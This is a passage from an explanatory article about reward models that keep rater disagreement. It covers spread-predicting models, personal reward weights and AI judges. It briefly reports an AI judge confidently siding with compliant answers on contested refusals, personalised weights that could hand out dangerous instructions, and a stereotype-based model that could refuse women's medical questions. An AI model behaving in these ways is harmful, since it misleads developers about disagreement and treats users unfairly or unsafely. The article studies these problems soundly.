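where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. In training, the researchers set ρ higher when more raters called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

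Suppose A's mean is 0.2 above B's and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 71% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 27% will significantly prefer A and 21% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would output the same gap of 0.2 in both cases.

The researchers trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives each model's AUC for distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, where 0.5 is chance.

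| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, trained on merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| One score per answer, trained on every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than chance at finding divided pairs, even when trained on every rater's label. Models that predicted a mean and spread did better than chance and were no worse at picking the preferred answer. The best detector is still weak. If its scores follow bell curves, sending the top-scoring tenth of pairs to extra raters would catch about a fifth of the divided pairs, compared with a tenth if pairs were chosen at random.

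These detectors did better than the failed attempt to predict physicians' splits from text, but Zhang and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of data. The closest thing to a transfer test was running one of them on WildBench, where it flagged many disputed refusals. It had been trained on HelpSteer2, where almost none of the disputes concerned safety, so it may have learned that some raters give refusals the lowest possible score. This is encouraging for the item claim, but nobody knows how many contested refusals it ranked below the 50 prompts the researchers read.

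Keeping every rater's judgment can also change how a chatbot behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* collected ratings in the United States and Germany and trained models on different social groups' ratings. The resulting models behaved differently, and training that preserved disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. A likely reason is that a majority vote labels an answer as not toxic when only one of three raters calls it toxic. Oesterling and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote would suppress some views among DICES raters.

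Neither result shows transfer between tasks. The groups had rated toxicity directly, so it isn't surprising that their ratings affected how toxic the models were. A better test would be to train models only on each group's helpfulness ratings, then check whether the models refused different requests.

### Shared features, personal weights

Detecting a divided crowd doesn't show who is on which side. A reward-feature model tries to do this by giving each person a set of weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write person *h*'s score for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

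$$r_h(x, y) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + w_{h2}\,\phi_2(x, y) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x, y)$$

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and each weight *w* is how much the person likes or dislikes that feature. Only the weights differ between people. The model learns the features from many raters' choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. For a new person, the developers keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights, which took as few as 30 comparisons in their simulations.

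This way of reusing summary ratings fails if the summaries never differ on a feature that matters for refusals. Suppose Ana and Ben care about two features, how much detail an answer gives and how much it helps with something risky. The model estimates the weight each of them gives these features from pairs of summaries that differ by one unit of detail and not at all in risk.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on risky help | Chance of picking the detailed summary | Chance of picking help with a lock over a refusal |
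|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in truth | 1 | −3 | 73% | 12% |
| Ben, in truth | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Either, as the model sees them | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Ana and Ben make the same choices about summaries. The helpful answer about the lock has one more unit of detail and one more unit of risk than the refusal, so their scores for it differ by 3 points. The model can't predict this because the two summaries in each pair are always equally risky. Any weight on risk fits the data equally well, even with millions more pairs of the same kind, so the weight stays at its starting value (here, zero). The model predicts that Ana and Ben will agree about the lock 61% of the time, but they would actually agree 32% of the time.

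In practice the problem would be worse, because the model would never have learned the risk feature. The material also limits transfer in the other direction. Oesterling and colleagues seeded the concept list they used to model DICES raters with categories of harm, so a rule about how someone treats weapons would not apply to a summary of a Reddit post about a road trip.

The model could predict the weight Ana gives to risk from the weight she gives to something else if the two were correlated across people. Perhaps people who dislike invented details in summaries also dislike risky help. But estimating that correlation requires collecting both kinds of judgment from the same people, and the team hoped to avoid running that study.

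A pooled reward model can't supply the missing features either. Barreto and colleagues took the features of a model trained without rater codes and gave each simulated user personal weights on them. The result was no better than the pooled model, so the features have to come from data that identify the raters. They also show mathematically that, with a fixed set of raters, some error remains however many ratings each person gives. The team would need many raters to learn features that suit new people, and many ratings from any one person to measure that person's weights well.

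### Real people or simulated ones?

The 500 new users in Barreto and colleagues' main tests were simulated. The researchers defined 13 features, such as an answer's length and its number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. After ten comparisons from a user, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance. Unlike real people, the simulated users followed exactly the kind of formula the model assumes and never made mistakes or changed their minds. In a second test, the researchers used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Those reward models had learned from human ratings, but each represented the average of many people.

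*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of real choices. Its system, AlignXplore+, reads a person's past choices and writes a summary of their preferences that other models can use for other tasks. Two of the system's three training sources, Amazon book reviews and a log of news reading called MIND, record what real people did. Language models wrote the example summaries it learned from, and the researchers kept only those that led a model to predict the person's actual choice.

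Liu and colleagues tested the system on nine benchmarks that involve recommending items, choosing between responses and writing them. They report that reusing summaries across tasks improved results by 14 percentage points in the best case. This is the most direct evidence here that a description of someone's preferences can be useful beyond the task that produced it. But the sources cover shopping, news and daily life, where people leave long records of their interests and a wrong guess does them little harm. Someone who reads thrillers will probably click on news about crime because the subject is the same, whereas a request for help with a lock has no such connection to a summary of a Reddit post.

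The results with people on more serious topics, in HugAgent and PRISM-X, were less encouraging.

### When a team assumes transfer

Suppose the team skips the refusal ratings and relies on a model trained on summaries. The model's scores for refusals would look as precise as its scores for summaries. On a request about picking locks, it might score the helpful answer far higher because that answer is clear and complete, even though half the public would object to it. The team would then train its chatbot to help every time, with no sign in the data that people disagree.

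AI judges already show this kind of false confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It also favoured refusals that recommended professional help over those that didn't. A developer who used these verdicts would adopt the judge's preferences about refusals without deciding to.

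Personalisation can also go wrong when the harm falls on someone other than the user. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single answer disappoints almost half of them every time, while personal weights would let each group have the answer it prefers. This works well for choices such as the length of a recipe, but a user's general preference for detailed instructions doesn't justify giving them instructions for making a poison.

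The formula for personal scores makes this mistake easy to make. If risk is treated as another feature with a personal weight, a strong enough taste for detail can outweigh it. Someone with a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on risk would get the dangerous answer. If that person has never rated a dangerous answer, the −1 is a guess.

Group labels make the guess worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model's reasoning relied on the assumption that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. A chatbot that used such reasoning could refuse a woman's medical question but answer the same question from a man. Yet no demographic trait explains more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES safety ratings. Developers can avoid this by using the same rule for everyone to decide which answers are acceptable, and using personal weights only to choose among the answers that pass.
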